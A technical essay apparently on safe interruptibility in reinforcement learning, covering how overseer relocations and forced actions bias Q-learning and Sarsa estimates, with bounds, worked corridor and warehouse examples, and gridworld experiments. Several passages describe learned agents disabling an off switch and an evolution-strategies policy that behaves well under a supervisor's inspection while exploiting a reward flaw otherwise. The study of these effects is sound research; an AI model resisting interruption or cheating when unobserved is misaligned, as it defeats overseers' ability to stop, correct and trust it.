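The result fails if runs can end, because a robot that ends its run gives up the chance of being relocated. Suppose a robot can end its run for a reward of 1 or wait for no reward. At each step of waiting, the overseer has a 0.2 probability of carrying it to a place worth 2. Without relocations, waiting one step before ending the run is worth 0.9. With them, waiting until the overseer moves it is worth about 1.29, so the robot never ends the run itself.

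### Relocations that depend on the place

Most overseers don't intervene at random. They step in at the top of the stairs or when it rains, so p and ν depend on the state and perhaps on the action. The Bellman equation for the disturbed action values can then be rearranged to isolate the effect of the relocation:

$$Q_d(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,V_d(\text{usual next state}) + \gamma\,p(s,a)\,\big[\,V_d(\text{destination}) - V_d(\text{usual next state})\,\big]$$

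Each value on the right is an average if there are several possible next states or destinations. The last term works like an extra reward for taking action a in state s. It is negative if the overseer tends to move the agent somewhere worse than where it was going, and positive if somewhere better. Bootstrapping then passes the effect back to earlier states, so the agent starts to turn away from s, or toward it, several steps before reaching it.

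Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot shows the first of these effects. The rewards (0.6 for sorting, 1 for carrying a box) and the even chance of rain are as before, but in their diagram, going outside is a separate step with a reward of 0. The example works only if the robot can stay outside and carry one box after another. If carrying a box took it back inside, each trip would take two steps for a total reward of 1, or 0.5 per step. That is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot would have no reason to go out even if it never rained.

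The table below shows the best achievable returns for a robot that is inside and choosing between its two actions, with γ = 0.9 and under the interpretation that the robot stays outside until it rains. The middle row is a variation in which the human lets the robot finish its box and collect the reward before carrying the robot in.

| | Sort boxes | Go outside |
|---|---|---|
| The human never intervenes | 8.70 | 9.00 |
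| Carried in when it rains, reward kept | 6.19 | 6.21 |
| Carried in when it rains, reward lost | 6.00 | 5.24 |

Relocation by itself lowers both values by almost a third and nearly closes the gap between them, but the robot still goes outside. The extra term in the equation is about −0.31, so the robot values its work as if each box earned 0.69 instead of 1. The lost reward reverses the choice, because outdoor work isn't worth the trip when half the rewards are lost. In the last row the relocation term is slightly positive, because sorting is now the better job and a lift back to the warehouse helps the robot. Orseau and Armstrong's intervention is therefore partly a relocation and partly an altered reward, and the robot gives up outdoor work once the chance of rain exceeds about 21 percent.

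An agent can also learn to seek relocations. Suppose that in the original corridor, where the run ends at the dock, a colleague carries the robot from cell 1 to cell 5 on half of the steps it begins in cell 1. The best action in cell 1 is then to push against the wall and wait to be carried, which is worth 0.818. Without the colleague, driving right from cell 1 was worth 0.656. From cell 2, turning back is now worth 0.736 and driving on to the dock 0.729, so the robot turns away from the dock and goes back to cell 1 to wait.

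Both behaviours are correct if relocations count as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong also worry about agents that can influence the intervention itself, for example by disabling the button that triggers it. By the same calculation, an agent that can disable the button will learn to do so if a state in which the button no longer works has a higher disturbed value than one in which it works.

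### How far off the estimates can be

For a fixed way of acting, the distance between disturbed and undisturbed values has a simple upper limit. Write V for the undisturbed value and let M be the largest undisturbed value minus the smallest. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

$$V_d - V = \gamma P_d\,(V_d - V) + \gamma p\,(\nu - P)\,V$$

where P, P_d and ν before a value mean the average over the next states they produce. The first term on the right can't exceed γ times the largest error in any state. The second can't exceed γpM, since even the worst relocation only exchanges the best state for the worst one. So the largest error is at most γ times itself plus γpM, and therefore

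$$|V_d(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\,p\,M}{1-\gamma}$$

The derivation also works when p and ν vary from state to state, if p in the formula stands for the highest relocation probability of any state. It also applies to the best achievable values, which Q-learning learns, because taking the maximum over actions can't increase the largest difference.

In the endless corridor, M is 2.442 − 1.602 = 0.840. If the overseer relocates the robot on one step in a hundred (p = 0.01), no value can be off by more than 0.09 × 0.840 ≈ 0.076. The largest actual error is 0.038 when the destination is always cell 1. With p = 0.2, the bound is 1.51, and the largest actual errors are 0.74 for relocations to cell 1 and 1.03 for relocations to cell 5.

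Results of this type are called simulation lemmas because they are usually used to bound the error in a value computed in an imperfect simulation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the first one to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) bounds the one-step error by the range of the values, as the derivation above does. The more common version, as in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), uses the largest value that any task with those rewards could have. The range is more informative for relocations because moving the agent does little harm if all states are worth about the same, however high their values are.

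Lobel and Parr show that the standard lemma becomes useless when relocations are frequent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no value can exceed 10. For p = 0.2 the standard lemma allows an error of 18. The reason is that it lets the two tasks drift apart by the same amount at every step, until they differ by more than is possible. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of how much the two tasks still have in common, which shrinks by a factor of at least 1−p per step. If relocations don't affect the rewards, their limit is

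$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

This gives 6.43 for p = 0.2. For p = 0.01 it gives 0.83, compared with 0.9 from the standard lemma, so the two hardly differ when relocations are rare.

No tighter limit is possible without further assumptions. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, one state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, another gives 0 forever, and the changed task occasionally moves the agent from the first to the second. An overseer who sometimes takes a robot from its workplace and locks it in a cupboard would have this effect. The formula equals the difference between the values of receiving 1 per step forever under the discount factors γ and γ(1−p), so the lower discount factor from the uniform case also describes the worst case.

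These limits apply to values. Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that learns the best behaviour for the changed task and then works in the original one loses at most twice the limit on the value error. With p = 0.01, that is at most 1.65 out of a possible 10. Once the human stops intervening, the warehouse robot that learned to stay inside loses 3 of the 9 it could have earned from there.

### Overseers whose habits change

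If p and ν keep changing, there is no single changed task and the estimates may never settle. They still can't wander arbitrarily far. *MDPs in Varying Environments* introduces a model for this situation, in which the next-state probabilities may be different at every step but must stay close to those of a fixed base task. *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* proves that Q-learning's estimates in such an environment eventually stay within

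$$\frac{2\,\gamma\,\varepsilon\,M}{1-\gamma}$$

of the base task's best action values, where M is now the range of those action values. The proof uses ε as a limit on the chance that the changed environment produces a different next state from the base task. For relocations that chance is at most p. The price of an unpredictable overseer, compared with the limit for a predictable one, is therefore a factor of 2.

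Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, cover more cases. They also allow the rewards to change, include temporal-difference learning, and require the changes to be small only in the long run, so any finite number of large changes does no lasting harm. Their bound on the long-run error is much looser. For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, it is 72, far more than any value in the task. The bound shows that the error is at most proportional to p, but it is too loose to serve as an estimate of the error.

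Csáji and Monostori also ran an experiment with something very close to unannounced relocation. A Sarsa agent looked for a goal in grids of 100 cells with ten mines. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for hitting a mine, and −5 for every other step. The agent landed in a random neighbouring cell, whatever action it chose, with a probability that changed at every step. For each setting they generated 1,000 grids and ran 10,000 episodes in each.

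| Upper limit on the relocation probability | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.5 |
| 0.1 | 48.8 |
| 0.2 | 41.4 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 |
| 1.0 | −46.0 |

Random changes to the rewards did less damage. With changes of up to 50 in either direction and no relocations, the agent still averaged 42.7. One likely reason is that random additions to a reward cancel out over time, while a relocation shifts the average of what the agent learns. However, the returns don't isolate the harm to the estimates. Csáji and Monostori measured them during the relocations, so the returns also include runs in which the agent chose well and landed on a mine anyway.

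### Relocations that fade out

There is one way for relocations to continue forever and still leave the undisturbed values as the limit: their probability has to shrink to zero in every state. This follows from a lemma that Orseau and Armstrong use in their own proofs and that goes back to Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. The lemma is about any table of errors Δ that a learner updates by

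$$\Delta_{t+1}(x) = (1-\alpha_t(x))\,\Delta_t(x) + \alpha_t(x)\,F_t(x)$$

Here x is an entry of the table and F is the error in the new target it moves toward. The errors go to zero with probability 1 if the table is finite, the step sizes meet the usual requirements, the variance of F does not grow too fast as the errors grow, and the expected size of F is at most γ times the largest current error, plus a disturbance c_t that goes to zero.

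The application to relocations is derived here. Let Δ be the difference between the Q-learning estimates and the undisturbed best action values, let p_t be the highest relocation probability in any state at time t, and let M be the range of the undisturbed best state values. The same subtraction as in the error bound gives

$$\big|\,\text{expected } F_t(s,a)\,\big| \le \gamma\,\max|\Delta_t| + \gamma\,p_t\,M$$

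So c_t is γ p_t M, which goes to zero if p_t does. The variance condition holds because the rewards are bounded and there are finitely many states. If the agent also keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge to the undisturbed values. Csáji and Monostori's theorem gives the same result, since its bound on the error is zero when the changes shrink to zero.

The probability of relocation may shrink as slowly as one likes, and the total number of relocations may be infinite, but the share of relocations among the recorded steps must go to zero. If p_t is 1/√t, the overseer moves the robot about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stops for good.

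Suppose an overseer in the original corridor sometimes carries the robot from cell 4 to cell 1, the estimate for cell 4 is a plain average of its targets, and the other estimates are correct. If the overseer intervenes on a tenth of the visits, the estimate converges to a value 0.031 too low. If the overseer instead intervenes on the nth visit with probability 1/√n, the expected error is 0.058 after 100 visits but falls to 0.006 after 10,000.

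The estimates converge only if the step sizes shrink. With a constant α of 0.5, a relocation in the tenth year of training changes the estimate as much as one on the first day. Such errors become rarer as p_t falls, so the estimates are close to correct most of the time, but they never converge.

The lemma applies only if the probability of intervention fades in each state, given that the agent is there. The number of interventions can fall without this happening. The warehouse robot that has learned to stay inside is rarely carried in from the rain, but whenever it does go out to explore, the chance that the human fetches it is still one half. Its estimate for outdoor work therefore stays at the disturbed value, which keeps the robot inside and the number of interventions low. Its overseer might mistake that low number for a sign that the problem has gone away.

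## Why does the guarantee for interruptible agents cover forced actions but not relocations?

When an agent is relocated without notice, its value estimates converge to the undisturbed values only if the probability of relocation shrinks to zero. By contrast, Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning rules still find the best behaviour for the uninterrupted task even if an operator forces the agent's actions with a probability that rises toward 1. Both results use the same convergence lemma, so the difference must come from how the two interventions affect the data.

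### Interruption as part of the agent

When someone stops a robot, it would normally treat the stop as caused by its environment. Orseau and Armstrong instead model the interruption as a change in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. When the operator presses a button, the agent temporarily switches to a different policy, and its records look as if it had chosen to switch.

Their interruption scheme has three parts, ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩. The function I gives the probability, in each situation, that an interruption should start. It could be 1 at the edge of a cliff or when a signal arrives from the operator's remote control, and 0 everywhere else. The interruption policy π^INT picks the actions during an interruption, for example by backing away from the cliff. The number θ, between 0 and 1, scales I down and can change over time. An agent whose own policy is π then takes action a in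 state s with probability

$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a\mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

θ is the chance that the agent obeys once a human has pressed the button, not the chance that a human presses it. At θ = 0.9, the agent ignores one press in ten. Orseau and Armstrong require θ to approach 1, so disobedience becomes rare, but early in training the agent may ignore the button often.

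Their definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures. Let the agent learn under interruptions until time t, and call its history up to then h_t. From there it could continue with its own policy π and no further interruptions, or with the best possible policy π*. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π^INT, some sequence of θ approaches 1 and still makes the difference in expected return vanish:

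$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[\,V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\,\big] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

A weaker version requires only that the average of this difference over time go to zero. Both versions describe the agent's behaviour in the long run, so interruptions may bias the agent for any finite time. Although neither version is about value estimates, the proof for Q-learning works by showing that the estimates converge to the correct values.

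An agent that has finished learning meets the definition trivially, because the designer can train it without interruptions, freeze its policy and add the override afterwards. The theorems matter for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them.

### Leaving room to explore

If the operator always interrupts in some state and the agent always obeys, the agent never finds out what its other actions do there, so the obedience rate θ has to stay below 1. The agent's exploration must also fade, or its policy would never become the best one. Orseau and Armstrong therefore need both the exploration rate ε and the disobedience rate 1 − θ to shrink, while the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

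One schedule that works uses the number of times n that the agent has visited the state, with ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. To try a given action at random, the agent must escape the interruption, then explore, then happen to pick that action out of m. The probability of all three is at least

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\varepsilon\,(1-\theta) = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}$$

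The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent tries the action infinitely often, but the sum grows slowly. With two actions and both constants equal to 1, the formula guarantees an expected total of only about seven tries in the first million visits. If disobedience fell as 1/n instead of 1/√n, an action that neither the interruption policy nor the agent's current preference selects would get an expected 1.3 tries over infinitely many visits.

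The other schedule sets ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the total number of steps, so both values are the same in every state. It leaves far more exploration. After a million steps, again with two actions and constants of 1, the agent tries each action at random at least once in about 380 visits. But θ has reached only 0.93 by then, and only 0.95 after a billion steps. *Enter the Matrix* objects that the method stops the agent from learning about lost reward only if θ changes slowly enough. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could approach 1 faster with some guarantee intact.

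### Two states and three learning rules

Orseau and Armstrong use a task with two states and two actions to show how an interrupted agent can go wrong. The discount factor is 0.5. In state s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, while b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in s₁. In s₂, a gives 1 and b gives 0. Interruptions occur only in s₂ and force the agent to take b. Suppose both actions in s₂ lead back to s₁.

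Without interruptions, the best plan is to take a every time, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Taking b in s₁ forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If θ is at least 0.5, the first a still earns 1, but the next reward averages at most 0.5 and is discounted by half, which adds at most 0.25. All later rewards together add at most 0.5, so always taking a is worth less than 1.75. An agent that maximises the reward it actually gets will therefore stay in s₁, where nobody interrupts it. Its plan remains 0.2 below the best value for the uninterrupted task forever, so the agent is not safely interruptible.

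Q-learning avoids this. When the agent takes a in s₁, it arrives in s₂ and updates Q(s₁, a) toward 1 plus half the higher of its two estimates for s₂. This update is the same whether or not the operator then interrupts. If the operator does interrupt, the agent takes b, gets 0 and updates Q(s₂, b), the estimate for the action it took. The reward for b is 0 in this task, and learning that does no harm because the maximum in s₂ comes from a. The agent loses only one chance to try a in s₂.

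The general proof works the same way. The target of each update depends on the reward, the next state and a maximum over estimates, none of which involves the interruption policy. Interruptions only change how often the agent updates each entry of its table. The exploration condition guarantees that every entry is updated infinitely often, so the estimates still converge to the values they would reach without interruptions. As the agent explores less and less, its own policy becomes the best one for the uninterrupted task.

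Sarsa fails because its target contains the action that comes next, and in s₂ the operator often chooses that action. Its estimates settle where

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\theta I(s')\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{\text{INT}}}Q(s',a') + \big(1-\theta I(s')\big)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, here over next states and over the actions of the interruption policy. As θ approaches 1, the two-state task gives these limits:

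| Learning rule | Q(s₁, a) | Q(s₁, b) | Q(s₂, a) | Q(s₂, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Sarsa | 1.45 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 |

Sarsa prefers b in s₁ whenever θ exceeds 0.3. In an ordinary task, Sarsa also learns from suboptimal actions, the random ones it takes to explore, but it still ends up with the best policy because exploration fades. Interruptions, however, become more reliable over time, so the disturbance in Sarsa's targets grows.

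Safe Sarsa differs from Sarsa only in its update, which uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the operator is about to force a different one. As in Q-learning, the update target then doesn't depend on the interruption, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that the rule is safely interruptible under the same exploration condition.

Orseau and Armstrong also ask whether an agent that isn't confined to a small table of states can be safely interruptible. They use an idealised agent devised by Lattimore and Hutter, which no computer could run. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random for a while. They prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for a variant that explores more often than the original, with θ = 1 − 1/log(t+1), which is about 0.93 after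 a million steps. The original exploration rate would have required θ = 1 − 1/log(log t), which is about 0.62 at that point. They offer the result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down.

### What a forced action leaves alone

How often a record "s, a, s′" turns up in the agent's data depends on three factors:

$$\Pr(s,a,s') = d(s)\; b(a\mid s)\; P(s'\mid s,a)$$

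d(s) is how often the agent is in state s, b(a | s) is how often it then takes action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is how often that action leads to state s′. A forced action changes b, which also changes d because an agent that acts differently ends up in different states, but it does not change P. Q-learning's limit depends only on P and the rewards, provided that every state-action pair continues to be sampled. A relocation changes which state follows an action, so it changes P, the factor on which the guarantee relies.

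Orseau and Armstrong define interruptions as changes to the agent's policy. They note that the function I, which determines when the agent is interrupted, could depend on the agent's whole past without breaking the proof, since it would still influence only the policy. But this definition excludes the intervention in their own warehouse example, where a human carries the robot in from the rain. For the theorems to apply, the robot would have to drive itself inside under the interruption policy π^INT.

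That suggests an overseer could replace some relocations with forced actions. Suppose the overseer wants to return the corridor robot from cell 4 to cell 1. Carrying it there in the middle of a step lowered its estimate for driving right in cell 4 from 0.9 to about 0.745. If the overseer instead makes the robot drive left three times, the robot records three ordinary, accurate steps, and that estimate doesn't change. This takes two extra steps and works only where the robot's own actions can take it to the destination.

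When several agents learn together, one intervention can be of both kinds. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the framework to agents that learn in the same environment. If two robots are carrying a table and an operator makes one of them stop, the stopped robot can record its forced action truthfully. But the other robot's push, which used to move the table, now moves nothing, so the same action has a different result.

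### The wrong action in the log

Even with a single robot, the guarantee holds only if the robot logs the action it carried out, not the one it intended. If the overseer changes an attempted *right* in cell 4 to *left* but the robot still logs *right*, the forced action is in effect a relocation, because the log is the same as if the robot had driven right and someone had then moved it to cell 3.

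The table shows the value Q-learning eventually assigns to driving right in cell 4 when the overseer intervenes on a fixed share of the robot's attempts to do so. The run ends at the dock, and the correct value is 0.9.

| Share of attempts with an intervention | Forced left, logged as *left* | Forced left, logged as *right* | Carried to cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.756 | 0.670 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.332 | 0.220 |
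| 99% | 0.900 | 0.045 | 0.026 |

In the first column, frequent intervention only slows learning. At 99 percent, only one attempt in a hundred shows the robot what *right* does, but that attempt is a fair sample, and the robot records the other 99 as *left*. In the other two columns, every intervention biases the estimate for *right*, and more data does not remove the bias. The probability of a truthfully logged forced action can therefore approach 1, as long as exploration never quite ends, while the probability of an unannounced relocation must fall to zero.

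*AI Safety Gridworlds* encountered the logging problem in practice. In its off-switch test, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal that gives a reward of 50, losing 1 per step. It must pass a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the run ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same test, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42, while the detour past the button takes 12 and scores 38. An interrupted run scores −100, so the direct route averages −29. An agent that learns disturbed values should therefore press the button, while one that learns undisturbed values should ignore it.

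The experimenters trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of DQN, did not, in line with Orseau and Armstrong's result. But this required a change to Rainbow's code. The interruption replaced the agent's proposed action, *left*, with *up*, which kept it where it was, and Rainbow had to learn from *up* instead of *left*.Each logged step then showed an agent pushing against a wall, rather than one being held in place as it tried to walk on.

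Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several steps before it bootstraps, and the experimenters also cut this to one step. This matters for the guarantee because a sum over several steps includes whatever the agent earned under somebody else's control, which brings part of Sarsa's weakness into Q-learning. They saw the effect in another test, where the agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves mostly at random. One-step Rainbow drank the whisky because it learns what the best policy would earn if the agent could follow it. With three-step sums, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

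In the whisky test, the designers want the agent to avoid the whisky. The property that keeps Rainbow from pressing the button also keeps it from accounting for damage it does to itself.

### Supervisors that inspect the whole policy

Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* treats both tests as cases of one model. It adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual description of a task. This function gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. It can represent an operator's override, a broken motor or the whisky. Because it can depend on the entire policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other states before letting it proceed.

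In this model, Q-learning still converges to the undisturbed values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt point out that random exploration alone can't ensure this, since the supervisor may override the random actions too. Sarsa has two versions here. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and also converges to the undisturbed values. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes. It accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the action the agent is choosing now.

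Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the agent's policy picks action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy is less than certain, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so a greedy agent should always choose it. Once it does, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the agent should go back to action 1.

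Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, account for every override because they try variations of a policy and keep those that score well, regardless of why.

Langlois and Everitt built a small task that distinguishes these responses. The agent first chooses between a simulation and reality, and 10 percent of the time it gets the other one. It can then complete its task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent gets −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all of its 100 training runs.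 The last column follows from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and completed its task would average a reward of 1.8. The supervisor doesn't change Q-learning's estimates at all, so the agent makes the same mistake every time. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well while the supervisor is watching and cheats when the results count. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's outcome may be preferable despite the low reward, because it shows the overseer that something is wrong with the reward function.

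They also repeated the off-switch and whisky tests on slightly altered grids, with 15 runs per algorithm. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed such differences to whether a method is off-policy or on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaved like Q-learning. The difference depends instead on whether the learning target uses the action the agent itself would choose or the one actually executed.

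No algorithm passed both tests, but a designer can get both right by choosing which action the agent logs. If the agent logs the action it intended after drinking the whisky, the staggering becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. Logging the intended action is therefore a mistake only if the designer wants values that the override doesn't affect. This method requires the override to depend only on the current state and the agent's action probabilities there, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor with the simulation.

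For the off-switch experiment, Langlois and Everitt used a fixed step size of 0.1, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. They explain in the appendix that with step sizes that shrink with the number of visits, the loss from a permanent interruption spread extremely slowly through the value estimates. Late in training, some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, which they attribute to the fixed step size.

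Orseau and Armstrong wondered whether methods that adjust a policy directly could be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt report one relevant experiment in their appendix. The agent chooses among three options that pay 1, 0 and −1, and a supervisor tends to pick whichever option the agent prefers least. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the best option and earned −0.46 on average. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, divided its choices about evenly between the first two options and earned −0.54. It neither ignored the supervisor nor adapted successfully, and Langlois and Everitt leave an explanation to future work.

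### A withdrawn result and some later tests

An experiment from early 2017 seemed at first to contradict the theory. In *Outdated* (the notebook's title since its retraction), Möhn trained Sarsa and Q-learning to balance a pole on a moving cart, and interrupted them whenever the cart moved more than one unit right of centre. Möhn reported that the interrupted learners kept further to the left. Sarsa spent four to six times as many steps there as it did without interruptions, and Q-learning two to three times as many.

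Stuart Armstrong pointed out a flaw in the comparison, and Möhn explained it in comments under the name rmoehn. An uninterrupted cart could cross the line, come back and keep adding steps to the count, but an interrupted cart could not, so even a learner that ignored interruptions would have seemed to avoid the right. The results also varied from run to run. In two of four further comparisons with Sarsa, the interrupted learner spent relatively more time on the right.

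For the revised notebook, Möhn fixed the count and used ten times as much data. For Sarsa, the average position was −0.12 with interruptions and −0.06 without. For Q-learning, it was −0.16 with interruptions and −0.07 without. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of the positions, which was 0.37 to 0.49. Möhn drew no conclusion and reported "more questions than answers".

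Neither version tests the theorems, because the interruption ended the run and reset the cart instead of forcing an action. Exploration also stayed at 10 percent, and the learners used traces and an approximation instead of a table. Möhn listed Orseau and Armstrong's actual scheme as a next step.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) directly compared ways of logging overridden actions in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five algorithms, with ten runs each, to stabilise a simulated quadrotor while a safety filter replaced unsafe actions. The agents learned from the action they had proposed, the action the filter carried out, the proposed action with a penalty for each override, or a mixture. Learning from the executed action helped when the filter substituted the safe action nearest to the proposed one, but lowered performance when the filter substituted a random safe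 action. The penalty worked best in both cases.

This result doesn't contradict the rule that the log should hold the executed action, because the goal was different. The filter stayed on throughout, and the score was the reward the agent earned with the filter's help. For that purpose, disturbed values are the right ones, and logging the proposed action produces them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes this arrangement as making the safeguard part of the environment, so that the agent can learn about it only through the data. Also, two of the five algorithms were versions of PPO, an on-policy method that isn't designed to learn from actions its own policy didn't choose. An agent that must later work without its filter would need to be tested with the filter switched off at the end.

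*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the off-switch grid, which was built for earlier agents, to language models. It keeps the same standard, that the agent should be indifferent to the interruption and leave the switch alone. The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa are about tables of values, so they don't predict how language model agents will behave.

### Interruptions at a known time

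Orseau and Armstrong left open what an agent should learn when it knows that an interruption is coming, such as the nightly 2 a.m. stop in their example. An agent with undisturbed values has no reason to resist the stop or to prepare for it. A robot with such values will start a ten-minute job at 1:55 as readily as at noon, and if a half-finished job is worth nothing, it will waste those five minutes every night. With disturbed values, the robot would learn that the job isn't worth starting, but it would also learn what it could gain by disabling the off switch.

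A fixed schedule is also a problem for the proof. If the time of day is part of the robot's state and the operator always stops it at 2 a.m., the robot never tries working at that hour. Its estimates for working then keep their initial values, and bootstrapping passes those arbitrary numbers back to the estimates for the minutes before. Keeping θ below 1 would solve this, but the robot would then work through the stop on some nights. If the time of day is not part of the state, the stops look like scattered forced actions and the theorem can apply, but the robot can't prepare for them.

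## If the agent knows it was moved, how can it protect its estimates?

Suppose the robot in the corridor now receives a signal whenever someone moves it. When it drives right in cell 4 and lands in cell 1, it knows that its action didn't take it there. A designer can use that knowledge to protect the robot's value estimates in several ways, from ignoring the step to giving the robot extra reward to make up for the lost progress. Each works only under certain conditions, which ordinary overseers often violate.

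### Skipping the affected step

The simplest remedy is to learn nothing from the affected step. The robot leaves its estimate for *right* in cell 4 unchanged and starts a new step in cell 1, which Q-learning allows.

Whether the remaining steps are fair samples depends on how the overseer decides when to step in. Let p(s, a, s′) be the probability that the overseer intervenes when action a in state s was about to lead to s′. Among the steps the robot keeps, s′ then follows with probability

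$$P_{\text{kept}}(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(1-p(s,a,s')\big)}{\sum_{y}P(y\mid s,a)\,\big(1-p(s,a,y)\big)}$$

If p is the same for every outcome s′, it cancels and leaves the environment's own probabilities. Even if the overseer relocates the robot on 99 of 100 attempts, the remaining attempt is still a fair sample. The probability of relocation may even approach 1, as with truthfully logged forced actions, provided the robot still completes every action in every state infinitely often.

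If p depends on the outcome, skipping introduces a bias. Suppose a robot can reach its dock by a detour, which always earns 0.5, or along a narrow ledge. On the ledge it earns 1 the four times in five it gets through and −4 the one time in five it falls, so the ledge is worth 0 on average. An overseer grabs the robot whenever it tips over, and the robot skips every step on which this happens.

| What the overseer does | Learned value of the ledge |
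|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Removes the robot on 90% of all attempts, at random | 0 |
| Catches half of the falls | 0.44 |
| Catches 90% of the falls | 0.88 |
| Catches every fall | 1 |

Once the overseer catches more than about 56 percent of the falls, the robot prefers the ledge to the detour, so more careful oversight makes the robot more reckless.

El Mhamdi and colleagues state in the appendix to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for a learner to skip interrupted steps without biasing its estimates, the probability of an interruption given the state and action must not depend on the reward or the next state. In the extreme case they describe, a learner skips every step that leads to one particular state and concludes that it can never reach that state.

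The overseer can meet the condition by deciding early, for example by picking up the robot whenever it heads for the ledge. But deciding early isn't enough if the overseer knows something that the robot's state leaves out. If the overseer sees ice that the robot's sensors miss, and steps in only on icy days, the robot is left with records from dry days.

Skipping also prevents the agent from learning about any action the overseer always interrupts. Suppose somebody puts the robot back in cell 1 whenever it tries to drive right in cell 4. The robot skips the update every time, so its estimate for that action keeps its initial value. If the initial value is 0, the robot never learns that the corridor leads to a reward, and the estimates for cells 1 to 4 all stay at 0. If the initial value is 2, the estimates for cells 3, 2 and 1 end up at 1.8, 1.62 and about 1.46, and the robot keeps returning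 to cell 4 for a reward it never gets.

### Deleting the whole run

A learner that uses whole returns can't just skip one step, because every reward after the jump came from a place the robot didn't reach by itself. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite a counterexample by Stuart Armstrong that shows why deleting the entire run is worse than skipping a step.

An agent starts in state s₀ and chooses between two actions. Action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to s₁, and from there the agent moves with equal probability to s₄, earning 2/3, or to s₃, earning nothing. So s₁ is worth 1/3, a is worth γ/3, and the agent should choose b. If an operator interrupts the agent every time it enters s₃, and the designer deletes those runs, then s₁ always leads to s₄ in the runs that remain. The estimate for s₁ rises to 2/3 and the estimate for a rises to 2γ/3, which is more than γ/2. The agent therefore switches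 to a, enters s₃ more often, and is interrupted more often.

The bias can arise even if the operator sometimes fails to interrupt. With these probabilities, a overtakes b once the operator interrupts more than two thirds of the visits to s₃.

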